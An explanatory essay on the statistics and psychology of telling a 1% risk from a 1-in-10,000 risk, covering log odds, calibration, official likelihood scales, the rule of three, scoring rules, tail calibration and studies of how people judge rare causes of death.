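# Whether anyone can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk

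## What is the difference between a 1% risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk?

Risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For common harms, such as house fires, people estimate the likelihood by counting past cases. Severe pandemics, dam failures and large releases of radiation have few or no past cases to count, so people rely on models and judgement, and often arrive at probabilities of 1% or less. Engineers, insurers, intelligence analysts and some developers of advanced AI systems work with numbers of this size. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk estimates for advanced AI as more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering.

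A 1% risk is one chance in 100. A 1-in-10,000 risk, or 0.01%, is a hundred times smaller. In both cases the event will probably not happen, so a person who confuses the two may never find out.

Confusing the two risks can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a government learns of a hazard that would kill a million people if it struck in the coming year, and can fund only one of two programmes. One would remove the hazard, and the other would save 1,000 lives by improving roads and hospitals. If the hazard has a 1% chance of striking, the expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) are 10,000, so removing it would save ten times as many lives on average as improving roads and hospitals. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths are 100, and improving roads and hospitals would be ten times better. The two programmes are equally good at 1 in 1,000. A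 government that especially wanted to avoid mass disasters might set a lower threshold for removing the hazard, but it would still have to judge whether the risk was above or below that threshold.

### Percentages, odds and log odds

A 1% risk is 100 times as large as a 1-in-10,000 (0.01%) risk, so the expected deaths in the example are also 100 times as high. This is a difference of two orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The two risks look close on a percentage scale because they are only 0.99 percentage points apart, slightly less than the gap between 50% and 51%.

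Odds and log odds make the ratio easier to see. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by ten.

| Probability | Percentage | Odds | Log odds (base 10) | Expected deaths if a million lives are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
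| 1 in 2 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 | 100 |

A 1% risk is 100 times as likely as a 1-in-10,000 risk, and a certainty is 100 times as likely as a 1% risk, so the two gaps are equal on a logarithmic scale of probability. Log odds are nearly identical to that scale for small probabilities but differ from it for large ones, because certainty has infinite log odds. In log odds, the step from 1 in 10,000 to 1% is about the same size as the step from 1% to an even chance.

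Log odds are also a natural measure of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, and a positive test result is about 100 times more likely in a sick person than in a healthy one, then one positive result raises the probability of disease from 1 in 10,000 to about 1%. A second, independent positive result raises it to about 50%. So mistaking a 1-in-10,000 risk for a 1% risk is as large an error as imagining a positive result from a very good medical test.

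### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 buildings. Half are wooden workshops, each with a 1% chance of fire in a given year. The other half are concrete offices, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance. In a typical year, about 100 workshops and one office catch fire. Across all the buildings, the base rate, meaning how often an event has happened among comparable cases, is therefore about 0.5%.

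Anna, a forecaster who knows only this overall figure, gives every building a 0.5% chance of fire. She is well calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match the frequencies, because about 0.5% of the buildings do catch fire. But she has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to more likely events, so her forecasts can't help anyone decide which buildings need sprinklers.

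Boris has inspected the buildings and gives each workshop a 10% chance of fire and each office 1%. His discrimination is as good as the two types of building allow, so an insurer could safely follow his advice on where to install sprinklers first. But his calibration is terrible, because he expects 1,000 workshop fires when there are about 100, and 100 office fires when there is about one.

Meteorologists have long distinguished these qualities. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference page from a working group on testing weather forecasts, defines "resolution" as the ability to sort events into groups that turn out differently. A forecasting system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong, as Boris's are. Meteorologists also have a counterpart to Anna's method, the "climatology" forecast, which repeats the long-run average every day.

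Forecasters usually start an estimate from a base rate, but that rate depends on which cases they count as comparable. For a concrete office, the fire rate among all the insurer's buildings is about 50 times too high, and only the rate among concrete offices is right. The insurer can look up both rates, but a hazard that has never occurred has no obvious comparison class, and two careful people can choose classes whose rates differ by a factor of 100.

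### Ranking, order of magnitude and exact numbers

To "tell" a 1% risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk can mean at least three different things:

- Ranking the two risks correctly. Boris can do this. He knows that a workshop is likelier to burn than an office, and he would know it even if he never used a number.
- Placing each risk in the right order of magnitude. Boris fails here, because his figures are too high by a factor of 10 for workshops and 100 for offices. A colleague, Clara, who gave workshops 2% and offices 1 in 20,000 would succeed, with each figure out by only a factor of two.
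- Giving an accurate number, which here means 1% for a workshop and 0.01% for an office.

People can have one of these abilities without the next, and different decisions require different ones. If the insurer only has to choose where to spend a fixed sprinkler budget, ranking is enough. The government with the million lives at stake needs more than a ranking, because it could be quite sure that the hazard is more likely than an asteroid strike and less likely than a bad flu season, and still not know whether the probability is above or below 1 in 1,000.

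The government does not need an exact number. If the true risk is 1%, estimates of 0.5% and 2% lead to the same choice. Both risks are a factor of ten from the dividing line of 1 in 1,000, so the government chooses correctly as long as its error is smaller than that. If it estimates the 1% risk ten times too low and the 1-in-10,000 risk ten times too high, it gets 1 in 1,000 for both and can't tell them apart.

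Exact numbers are also the hardest of the three to check. Clara would notice within a year that her 2% for workshops was wrong, because she would expect 200 fires and see about 100. Even with 10,000 offices, she would need many years of records to notice that her 1 in 20,000 for offices was wrong, because she would expect one fire every two years and see an average of about one a year.

### Why a probability needs a period and a unit

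A risk of 1 in 10,000 has no definite meaning without a period or unit, such as per year, per flight or per chatbot query. A 1-in-10,000 chance per year is a modest risk for a single building. The same chance of a crash per flight would be intolerable, because an airport with 1,000 departures a day would have a crash about every ten days. A chatbot that receives ten million queries a day and gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 of them gives about 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

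Converting from one period to another takes a short calculation. If a hazard has a 1-in-10,000 chance of striking in any one year, the chance of getting through that year safely is 0.9999. The chance of getting through 100 years in a row is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.990. The risk over the century is what remains, about 0.995%, or roughly 1%. In general, if the probability per period is *p*, the chance of at least one event in *n* periods is

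1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Multiplying *p* by *n* gives nearly the same answer as the formula when the product is small, but overstates the risk when it is larger. For a 1% annual risk over 100 years, multiplying gives a 100% chance of disaster, while the formula gives 63%.

An expert who puts a risk at 1% per century agrees almost exactly with one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 per year, though their numbers look a hundred times apart. Two people who both say "1%" may disagree by a factor of 100 if one means per year and the other means per century.

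The formula assumes that the risk is the same in every period and that the periods are independent. Neither assumption holds for every hazard. For example, if there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a dam stands on an undiscovered geological fault, that chance does not grow to 1% over a century, because the passing years don't change whether the fault is there.

The UK's National Risk Register is a public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines likelihood in the register as the chance that a scenario occurs at least once in five years for accidents and natural hazards, or in two years for malicious acts. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says the period for malicious acts is shorter because these threats can change much more quickly. A 1% likelihood therefore means about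 0.2% per year for a flood but about 0.5% per year for a cyberattack.

Officials can get these conversions wrong too. The register is based on a classified assessment, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published part of that assessment's methodology. In general, a risk qualifies for the assessment if evidence suggests a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. Further down, the same page gives the cut-off as a "1 in 100,000 chance (0.00001 %)" over the next one to two years. The period is different, and the percentage is too small by a factor of 100. One in 100,000 is 0.001%, while 0.00001% is 1 in 10 million.

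### Official word scales

Many official bodies express likelihood in words and publish a scale that gives a range of probabilities for each word. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out the scale that American intelligence analysts follow. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the "probability yardstick" for British analysts. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. The National Risk Register uses numbered scores instead of words. The table shows the lowest band of each scale and where the two risks fall on it, taking both as probabilities over whatever period the assessment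 covers.

| Scale | Lowest band | Where 1% falls | Where 1 in 10,000 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence (ODNI) | "Almost no chance" or "remote": 1–5% | Bottom edge of the lowest band | Below the scale |
| UK intelligence yardstick (UK government) | "Remote chance": above 0% to about 5% | "Remote chance" | "Remote chance" |
| IPCC (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | "Exceptionally unlikely": 0–1% | Top edge of the lowest band | "Exceptionally unlikely" |
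| UK National Risk Register (UK government) | Score 1: below 0.2% | Border between scores 2 and 3 | Score 1 |

American analysts have no correct term for a 1-in-10,000 chance. They would probably write "remote", and a reader who looked the word up would find a figure at least 100 times too high. "Remote" is correct on the British yardstick, but it covers everything from just above zero to about 5%, so the reader couldn't tell that the analyst meant 1 in 10,000.

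The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. That is a fair argument against separating 3% from 4%. It also justifies putting 1% and 0.01% in the same wide band if analysts cannot place rare events in the right order of magnitude. If they can, the single band discards information that a minister might need.

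The IPCC gives its authors more freedom. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution or a numerical range to verbal terms when the information is good enough. They ask for numbers on a distribution's extremes because unlikely outcomes can have very large effects. They also warn that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences seem more severe. But the verbal scale has not changed, and "exceptionally unlikely" still means 0–1% in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for its Sixth Assessment Report.

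Of the four, only the National Risk Register clearly separates the two risks. Its bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The Cabinet Office describes the scale as logarithmic, with each band about five times as likely as the one before. A natural hazard with a 1% chance per year has a 4.9% chance over the register's five years, so it scores 3. A hazard with a 1-in-10,000 chance per year has a 0.05% chance over the same period, so it scores 1.

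The separation disappears when officials translate the scores into words. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives its three lowest bands the same label from the intelligence yardstick, "Remote chance (0-5%)". Based on 2023 figures reported by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that label would cover both a failure of the national electricity transmission system (1–5%) and a radiation release from an overseas nuclear site (less than 0.2%). The numerical scale also gives its lowest score, 1, to both a 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-100,000 risk, which are again a hundredfold apart.

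## How many outcomes are needed to check such an estimate?

A minister who doubts an official estimate of 1 in 10,000 may find that the event has never happened. A 1% risk can also produce a long run without an event, so the minister needs enough trials to tell the two risks apart. A trial is an occasion on which the event could have happened, such as a flight, a surgical operation or a year in the life of a dam.

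### Evidence for one risk over the other

Suppose that the risk per trial is either 1% or 1 in 10,000 and that nothing else is possible. A trial passes without the event 99% of the time if the risk is 1%, and 99.99% of the time if it is 1 in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, each event-free trial multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller risk by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. This is very weak evidence, but it compounds. After *n* independent trials without an event, the odds have grown by a factor of

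(0.9999/0.99)ⁿ,

which reaches 20 after about 300 trials.

One event is much stronger evidence than one trial without an event. An event is 100 times as likely under a 1% risk as under a 1-in-10,000 risk, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 100. It takes about 460 event-free trials to cancel that out.

Three hundred trials are enough to distinguish the two risks fairly well. An observer who concludes "1%" if the event happens at least once, and "1 in 10,000" if it never does, will be wrong about 5% of the time when the risk is 1% and 3% of the time when it is 1 in 10,000. But someone whose prior odds were 100 to 1 in favour of 1% would still favour it by 5 to 1 after 300 trials without the event.

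### Why the smaller number is harder to confirm

A hazard's true risk may be neither 1% nor 1 in 10,000. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would also produce 300 event-free trials about 74% of the time, compared with 97% for 1 in 10,000. So 300 event-free trials are good evidence against a 1% risk, but they hardly distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians deal with this by calculating an upper bound. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For *n* trials with no events, it is the value of *p* that solves

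(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small risks the solution is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a serious complication themselves. By this rule, the upper bound is 1% after 300 event-free trials and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000.

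| Trials without an event | Chance of this record if the risk is 1% | Chance if the risk is 1 in 10,000 | Factor in favour of 1 in 10,000 over 1% | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 1.1 | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 2.7 | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 97% | 20 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 21,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Practically zero | 5% | Astronomical | 0.01% |

After 1,000 trials without an event, a 1% risk is practically ruled out, but the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 0.3%, which is still 30 times as high as 1 in 10,000.

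An observer needs to see around ten events to estimate a risk to within a factor of about two. That takes about 1,000 trials for a 1% risk and 100,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk. Even 30,000 trials will usually not confirm a true risk of 1 in 10,000, because they would produce three events on average, and none at all 5% of the time.

Treating an upper bound as a best estimate can also overstate a risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. If 1,500 people took the drug without the side effect, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 500, even if the true rate is 1 in a million.

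The same mistake could mislead the government with a million lives at stake. That government should remove its hazard only if the risk is above 1 in 1,000. After 2,000 event-free trials, the upper bound is 0.15%. If the government used this bound as its estimate, it would expect 1,500 deaths and remove the hazard. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) discusses an alternative for banks that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Applied to the government's record, this method gives an average risk of about 0.05%, or 500 expected deaths, so the money should go to roads and hospitals instead.

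But a different starting point can change the answer. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people claiming no prior knowledge, would halve the estimate again. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using everything already known about the hazard instead of a supposedly neutral starting point or a cautious upper bound. That is sensible, but when the record is short, the result depends mostly on the prior judgement that the minister wanted to check.

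*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that upper bounds become even more pessimistic when multiplied. Suppose an accident requires two safeguards to fail, and each has passed 300 tests. Multiplying the two 1% bounds gives 1 in 10,000, which is overcautious because the safeguards are unlikely to both be as bad as their bounds. This method takes only 600 tests to reach 1 in 10,000, instead of 30,000, but it works only if the safeguards fail independently.

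### When trials are correlated or conditions change

If an insurer covers 10,000 separate offices, fires in them are nearly independent, so one year provides nearly 10,000 trials of the fire risk. But if the offices are all in one city, one year provides only one trial of the risk of a major earthquake, because the same earthquake would affect them all.

Loans fall between these extremes, because a recession makes many borrowers default at once. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, calculated upper bounds on the probability of default for groups of borrowers with no defaults in a year. They did this both for independent borrowers and for borrowers all affected by a shared factor, using the lowest correlation that international banking rules then assumed for companies.

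| Borrowers, none of whom defaulted | 95% upper bound if independent | 95% upper bound if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% |
| 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% |

A year without defaults among the 700 correlated borrowers is only about as reassuring as one among 200 independent borrowers, because it may just have been a good year for the economy.

A yearly risk provides only one trial a year. Favouring 1 in 10,000 over 1% by 20 to 1 would take 300 years without the event, and bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000, about six times as long as people have kept written records. Few hazards stay the same for even 300 years, and trials from before a major change may be weak evidence of the present risk. If people created a hazard 80 years ago and it has never struck, the record favours the smaller risk by only 2.2 to 1. If engineers rebuilt a dam ten years ago and it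 has not failed since, its record favours the smaller risk by 1.1 to 1. Researchers studying an AI model can gather evidence much more easily, because they can put thousands of queries to the same model.

### What scoring rules reward

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities on many questions and are ranked by their average score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, and both are "proper", which means forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they believe.

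If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected cost of the error is (*q* − *p*)² on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score it is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

| True probability | Stated probability | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
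| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The Brier score penalizes confusing a 1% risk with a 1-in-10,000 risk no more than it penalizes giving a fair coin a 51% chance of heads. The logarithmic score penalizes an estimate of 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1% more than it penalizes giving the coin a 60% chance of heads.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues that meteorologists should abandon the Brier score because it can favour calling a rare event impossible. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson finds this absurd, because 1 in 400 is a reasonable attempt and zero is disastrous. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. But Jewson is wrong to suggest that the logarithmic score favours 1 in 400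 in every sample, because the forecast of zero scores better until the event happens.

The logarithmic score also doesn't reduce the number of questions needed to separate the two risks. The gap between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the factor in the table of event-free trials, so 300 questions without an event put the forecaster who said 1 in 10,000 ahead by ln 20, or about 3 points. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) connects this to a theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test separates two fully specified hypotheses better than one based on their likelihood ratio, so a different scoring rule can't make up for having too few outcomes.

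Tournaments teach forecasters little about very small probabilities. Suppose that ten independent questions in a tournament each have a true probability of 1%. There is about a 90% chance that none of the events happens, and then forecasters who said 1 in 10,000 score better than those who correctly said 1%.

Tournaments also select poorly for the ability to tell 1% from 1 in 10,000. A person could win without it because other questions affect the rankings far more. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% gets a Brier score 0.05 better than one who gave it 70%. That difference on one question is about 500 times the expected penalty for confusing the two small risks. The observed score is also random and can be far from its expected value when there are few cases, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains.

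### Judging forecasters only by disasters

Outside tournaments, people often judge forecasts only after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If critics look only at those cases, the forecaster who gave the highest probability always scores best, so someone who predicts a catastrophe every year will beat someone who correctly says 1%.

Scientists can face serious consequences when a disaster follows their assessment of a risk. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors had accused them of failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Whatever the merits of that case, a single disaster doesn't prove that a low estimate was wrong, because an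 expert who correctly gives 1 in 10,000 to each of 10,000 hazards should expect one of them to occur.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated observations. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. An "extremist" had the same information but always added 2.5 to the prediction, on a scale where the observations had a standard deviation of 1. The average error was 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. But the extremist looked better on the highest 5% of observations alone, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the good forecaster.

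They found the same reversal in forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best scores over the whole period scored worse than a simpler one when they counted only the most extreme 10% or so of quarters. Judged on those quarters alone, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill.

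Forecasters who know how others will judge them may exaggerate on purpose. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that questions its demand forecast when strawberries sell out by midday. If nobody checks the forecast on ordinary days, the forecaster can overstate the chance of extreme demand without facing any consequences.

Lerch and colleagues propose scoring every case, including those in which nothing happened, which removes the bias in favour of alarmists. It is also safe to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome, for example by counting how many of the events to which a forecaster gave 1% happened. Special scoring rules can give extra weight to extreme outcomes and still be proper. But they added little in the simulations, and where no extreme outcome occurred, they favoured whoever had given it the smallest probability. Even when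 every case is scored, forecasters who underestimate the risk still look better than they should over a short record without disasters.

### Testing calibration in the tails

Floods, storms and financial losses vary in size, so forecasters often give a probability distribution over all possible sizes. Such a forecast can be right about ordinary outcomes and badly wrong about the tail of the distribution, which contains the extreme ones.

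Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast can have a good expected score under any proper scoring rule and still be badly wrong about extreme events. For example, a forecast could mix the true distribution of flood heights with a tiny share, say one part in a million, of a distribution with a much heavier tail. As that share shrinks, the loss in expected score shrinks to zero. But for sufficiently extreme floods, nearly all of the forecast probability comes from the false distribution, so the forecast can overstate their risk by any factor. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem.

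This theorem applies to the far end of a distribution, where the expected difference in score can be too small to detect with any realistic number of observations. It doesn't rule out telling a 1% risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk on a yes-or-no question, where the expected difference is fixed and a few hundred independent trials can reveal it.

Allen and colleagues propose testing the tail directly, with two checks above a high threshold:

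- **Occurrence.** Divide the number of times the outcome exceeded the threshold by the sum of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to exceeding it. The ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 100 would mean that the forecaster had said 1 in 10,000, on average, for events that happened 1% of the time.
- **Severity.** Look only at the outcomes above the threshold and check whether their sizes match the forecasts. For example, about half should be larger than the median size that the forecaster expected for such cases.

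They applied these checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two statistical methods for correcting the raw forecasts had average scores within about 1% of each other. The method with the slightly better score badly underestimated heavy rain, so a weather service that chose by average score would have picked the wrong method for flood warnings. The other method was much more reliable for heavy rain, though not perfect on every test.

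Better models do not necessarily solve this. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three kinds of model for British wind speeds, from simple formulas to flexible machine-learning systems, and found that none was well calibrated for extreme winds. They could improve calibration for these extremes by penalizing errors there during training, but this made the forecasts less well calibrated overall.

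Tail calibration tests still need outcomes in the tail. About 0.5% of past measurements had exceeded the highest rainfall threshold, 15 mm in a day, so a dataset of this size would contain roughly 400 such cases. It would contain about eight cases above a threshold with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded. Those eight might come from only two or three storms, since neighbouring stations often get the same rain.

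### Pooling different questions

A forecaster can answer 300 different questions about a single year. If the questions are sufficiently independent, their outcomes can serve as 300 trials, even though nobody can rerun the year.

Pooling many questions works well for testing whether an estimator can tell likelier events from less likely ones. Suppose Clara, the insurer's careful estimator, sorts 2,000 questions about world events into two equal piles, giving every event in one pile a 1% chance and every event in the other a 1-in-10,000 chance. If she is right, about ten events will happen in the 1% pile and probably none in the other. If she had sorted the questions at random, the chance of ten events all landing in the 1% pile would be about 1 in 1,000. So 2,000 questions can be enough to show that Clara puts likelier events in the right pile and that the average risk in her 1-in-10,000 pile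 is below 1%. Confirming that it is 1 in 10,000 would still take tens of thousands of questions.

Pooling forecasts can also hide a failure to tell a 1% risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk. A forecaster might give 1 in 1,000 to each of 10,000 questions and see ten events, exactly as expected. Every question may have had a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the average would be about the same if 900 questions had a risk of 1% and the other 9,100 had a risk of 1 in 10,000. In that case, the forecaster would be wrong by a factor of ten on every question and still have a perfect occurrence ratio. Allen and colleagues recommend repeating the checks within subgroups, which can expose errors that cancel overall. But each subgroup contains fewer events, and the analyst has to guess which subgroups matter.

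Sometimes pooling groups gives a tighter estimate only because of an assumption about how the groups compare. Pluto and Tasche consider a bank with 100 borrowers in its safest grade, 400 in the middle grade and 300 in the riskiest, none of whom has defaulted. With only the 100 safest borrowers, the upper bound on their default risk is about 3%, too high to be informative, even if defaults are independent. If the bank assumes that it has ranked the grades correctly, the safest borrowers can't be riskier than the rest, so it can use all 800 borrowers and lower the bound to 0.37%. That bound no longer holds if the ranking is wrong, and the bank can't check the ranking from a record with no defaults.

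Pooling forecasts of world events involves a similar assumption. A hundred questions about whether different banks will fail this year may amount to little more than one question about whether there will be a financial crisis. Even a good record on thousands of independent questions about elections and company failures is evidence about a forecaster's estimates for a new kind of pandemic only if the same methods work as well for pandemics, which the pooled outcomes can't test.

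## How do people judge and weigh very small probabilities?

Most people who face a rare risk have far fewer than 300 trials to learn from. They rely on memory, news reports and numbers from other people, and they can misjudge a probability or give it the wrong weight in a decision. One homeowner may believe that the chance of a flood this year is 1% when it is really 1 in 10,000. Another may know that the chance is 1 in 10,000 and still choose her insurance as if it were 1 in 500. She gives that probability more weight than its size warrants. Psychologists call this probability weighting.

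### Estimating how often people die of different causes

In the best-known study of beliefs about rare events, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 American students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was.

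In ten of the pairs, one cause of death was roughly 100 times as common as the other. On average, 82% of the students and 87% of the league members picked the right one. So most people could tell which of two risks was larger when they differed a hundredfold, but not reliably. Only half the students correctly said that lightning kills more people than vitamin poisoning, which is no better than guessing.

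They were worse at estimating how far apart the risks were. For the same ten pairs, the typical student judged the more common cause to be about 24 times as common, and the typical league member about 66 times, though individuals varied widely. Across all the pairs, the median student's ratio was wrong by a factor of 22.5 and the median league member's by 17.6. With an error of that size, a person could judge a hundredfold difference to be fivefold or two-thousandfold.

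Lichtenstein and colleagues then asked other students to estimate the number of deaths from each cause directly. To give them a sense of scale, they told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows the typical estimates (geometric means) for six causes.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Annual risk | Estimate, group told about car accidents | Estimate, group told about electrocution |
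|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 1 in 100 million | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 1 in 2.3 million | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 1 in 110,000 | 769 | 333 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 1 in 9,400 | 3,009 | 2,696 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 1 in 280 | 25,900 | 21,503 |
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 1 in 120 | 80,779 | 97,701 |

The estimates vary much less than the true figures. Students overestimated the risk of dying from the rarest causes and underestimated the risk from the most common ones. Two rows come close to the risks in question here. An American's annual risk of dying from any disease was a little under 1%, and the risk of dying from emphysema, a lung disease, was about 1 in 10,000. The true ratio between them was 80, but the students' estimates imply a ratio of 27 in one group and 36 in the other.

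The students underestimated deaths from emphysema by a factor of seven or eight, even though the risk was only 1 in 9,400, so the common summary of this study, that people overestimate small risks, is too broad. The group told about car accidents tended to overestimate causes of death that killed fewer than about 800 people a year, a risk of roughly 1 in 250,000, and to underestimate more common ones. In the other group, the turning point was around 250 deaths a year, or 1 in 800,000. The turning point depends on the range of risks people are considering and on the comparison they start from, so we can't conclude from this study that people will overestimate a 1-in-10,000 risk.

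Compression also depends on how well people know the subject. Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of English words, such as "the" and "cork", and with pairs of occupations. When one occupation was 100 times as common as the other, the best-fit line through people's answers puts the ratio at about 56. For words, it puts the ratio at about 220, so people exaggerated the difference. People read thousands of words a day but rarely see anyone die. They can evidently handle ratios of 100 or more when they have seen enough cases.

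Compression aside, people gave some causes much higher estimates than others. Homicide killed half as many Americans as diabetes, but both groups thought it killed about four times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge frequency partly by how easily examples come to mind. They checked 184 days of a local newspaper and found reports of 278 homicide deaths and no deaths from diabetes. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, re-examined this result and concluded that the media are biased toward dramatic deaths but people's minds are not. If that is right, errors like this one need a different explanation.

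### Extreme odds

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people for the odds that their own answers were right. In some of the experiments, participants chose the more common of two causes of death. They gave odds of 100 to 1 or higher on about a quarter of their answers. About one in eight of these answers was wrong, whereas odds that high imply fewer than one in 100. Odds of 7 to 1 would have been about right.

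Suicide was more common than homicide, but about 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common. Many were willing to bet money on their odds, so they were not just careless with large numbers.

These people put the chance that they were wrong at 1% or less when it was about 12%, but students in the study of death rates greatly overestimated the smallest probabilities. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how the researchers sorted the answers.

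### How random error can produce both results

Suppose the insurer of the 10,000 workshops (each with a 1% risk of fire) and 10,000 offices (each with a 1 in 10,000 risk) hires another assessor, Dana, who makes random errors. A third of her estimates are ten times too low, a third are correct and a third are ten times too high.

An observer who knows the true risks can sort Dana's estimates by type of building. For offices, she says 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% equally often, which averages 0.037%. That is almost four times the true risk of 0.01%, because a tenfold error upward moves the average much more than a tenfold error downward. The observer will conclude that Dana overestimates small risks.

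An observer who sorts by what Dana said gets a different impression.

| Dana's estimate | Buildings that receive it | Actual risk of fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Offices | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Offices | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half offices, half workshops | About 1 in 200 |
| 1% | Workshops | 1% |
| 10% | Workshops | 1% |

When Dana gives odds of 100,000 to 1 against a fire, the correct odds are only 10,000 to 1. This observer concludes that she is overconfident and *underestimates* small risks. Both observers are looking at the same 20,000 estimates. Her most extreme estimates are extreme partly because the building really is very safe or very dangerous, and partly because of her errors.

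Some psychologists sorted people's probability judgements by the correct probability and concluded that people were too cautious. Others sorted answers by stated confidence and concluded that people were too sure of themselves. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same judgements. It then reproduced both with a model in which people have accurate judgements but add random error when they express them.

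Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who explain overconfidence in this way seem to use the word differently from the psychologists who first set out to explain it. This is a reasonable objection to the theory, since making random errors is not the same as thinking too highly of your own knowledge. But the cause matters less to someone who has to use the estimate. A minister who reads "1 in 10,000" in a report knows what the expert said but not the true risk, and so is in the position of the second observer. If the expert's errors are large and some of the hazards in such reports are much more dangerous than that, the true risk will on average be higher than 1 in 10,000.

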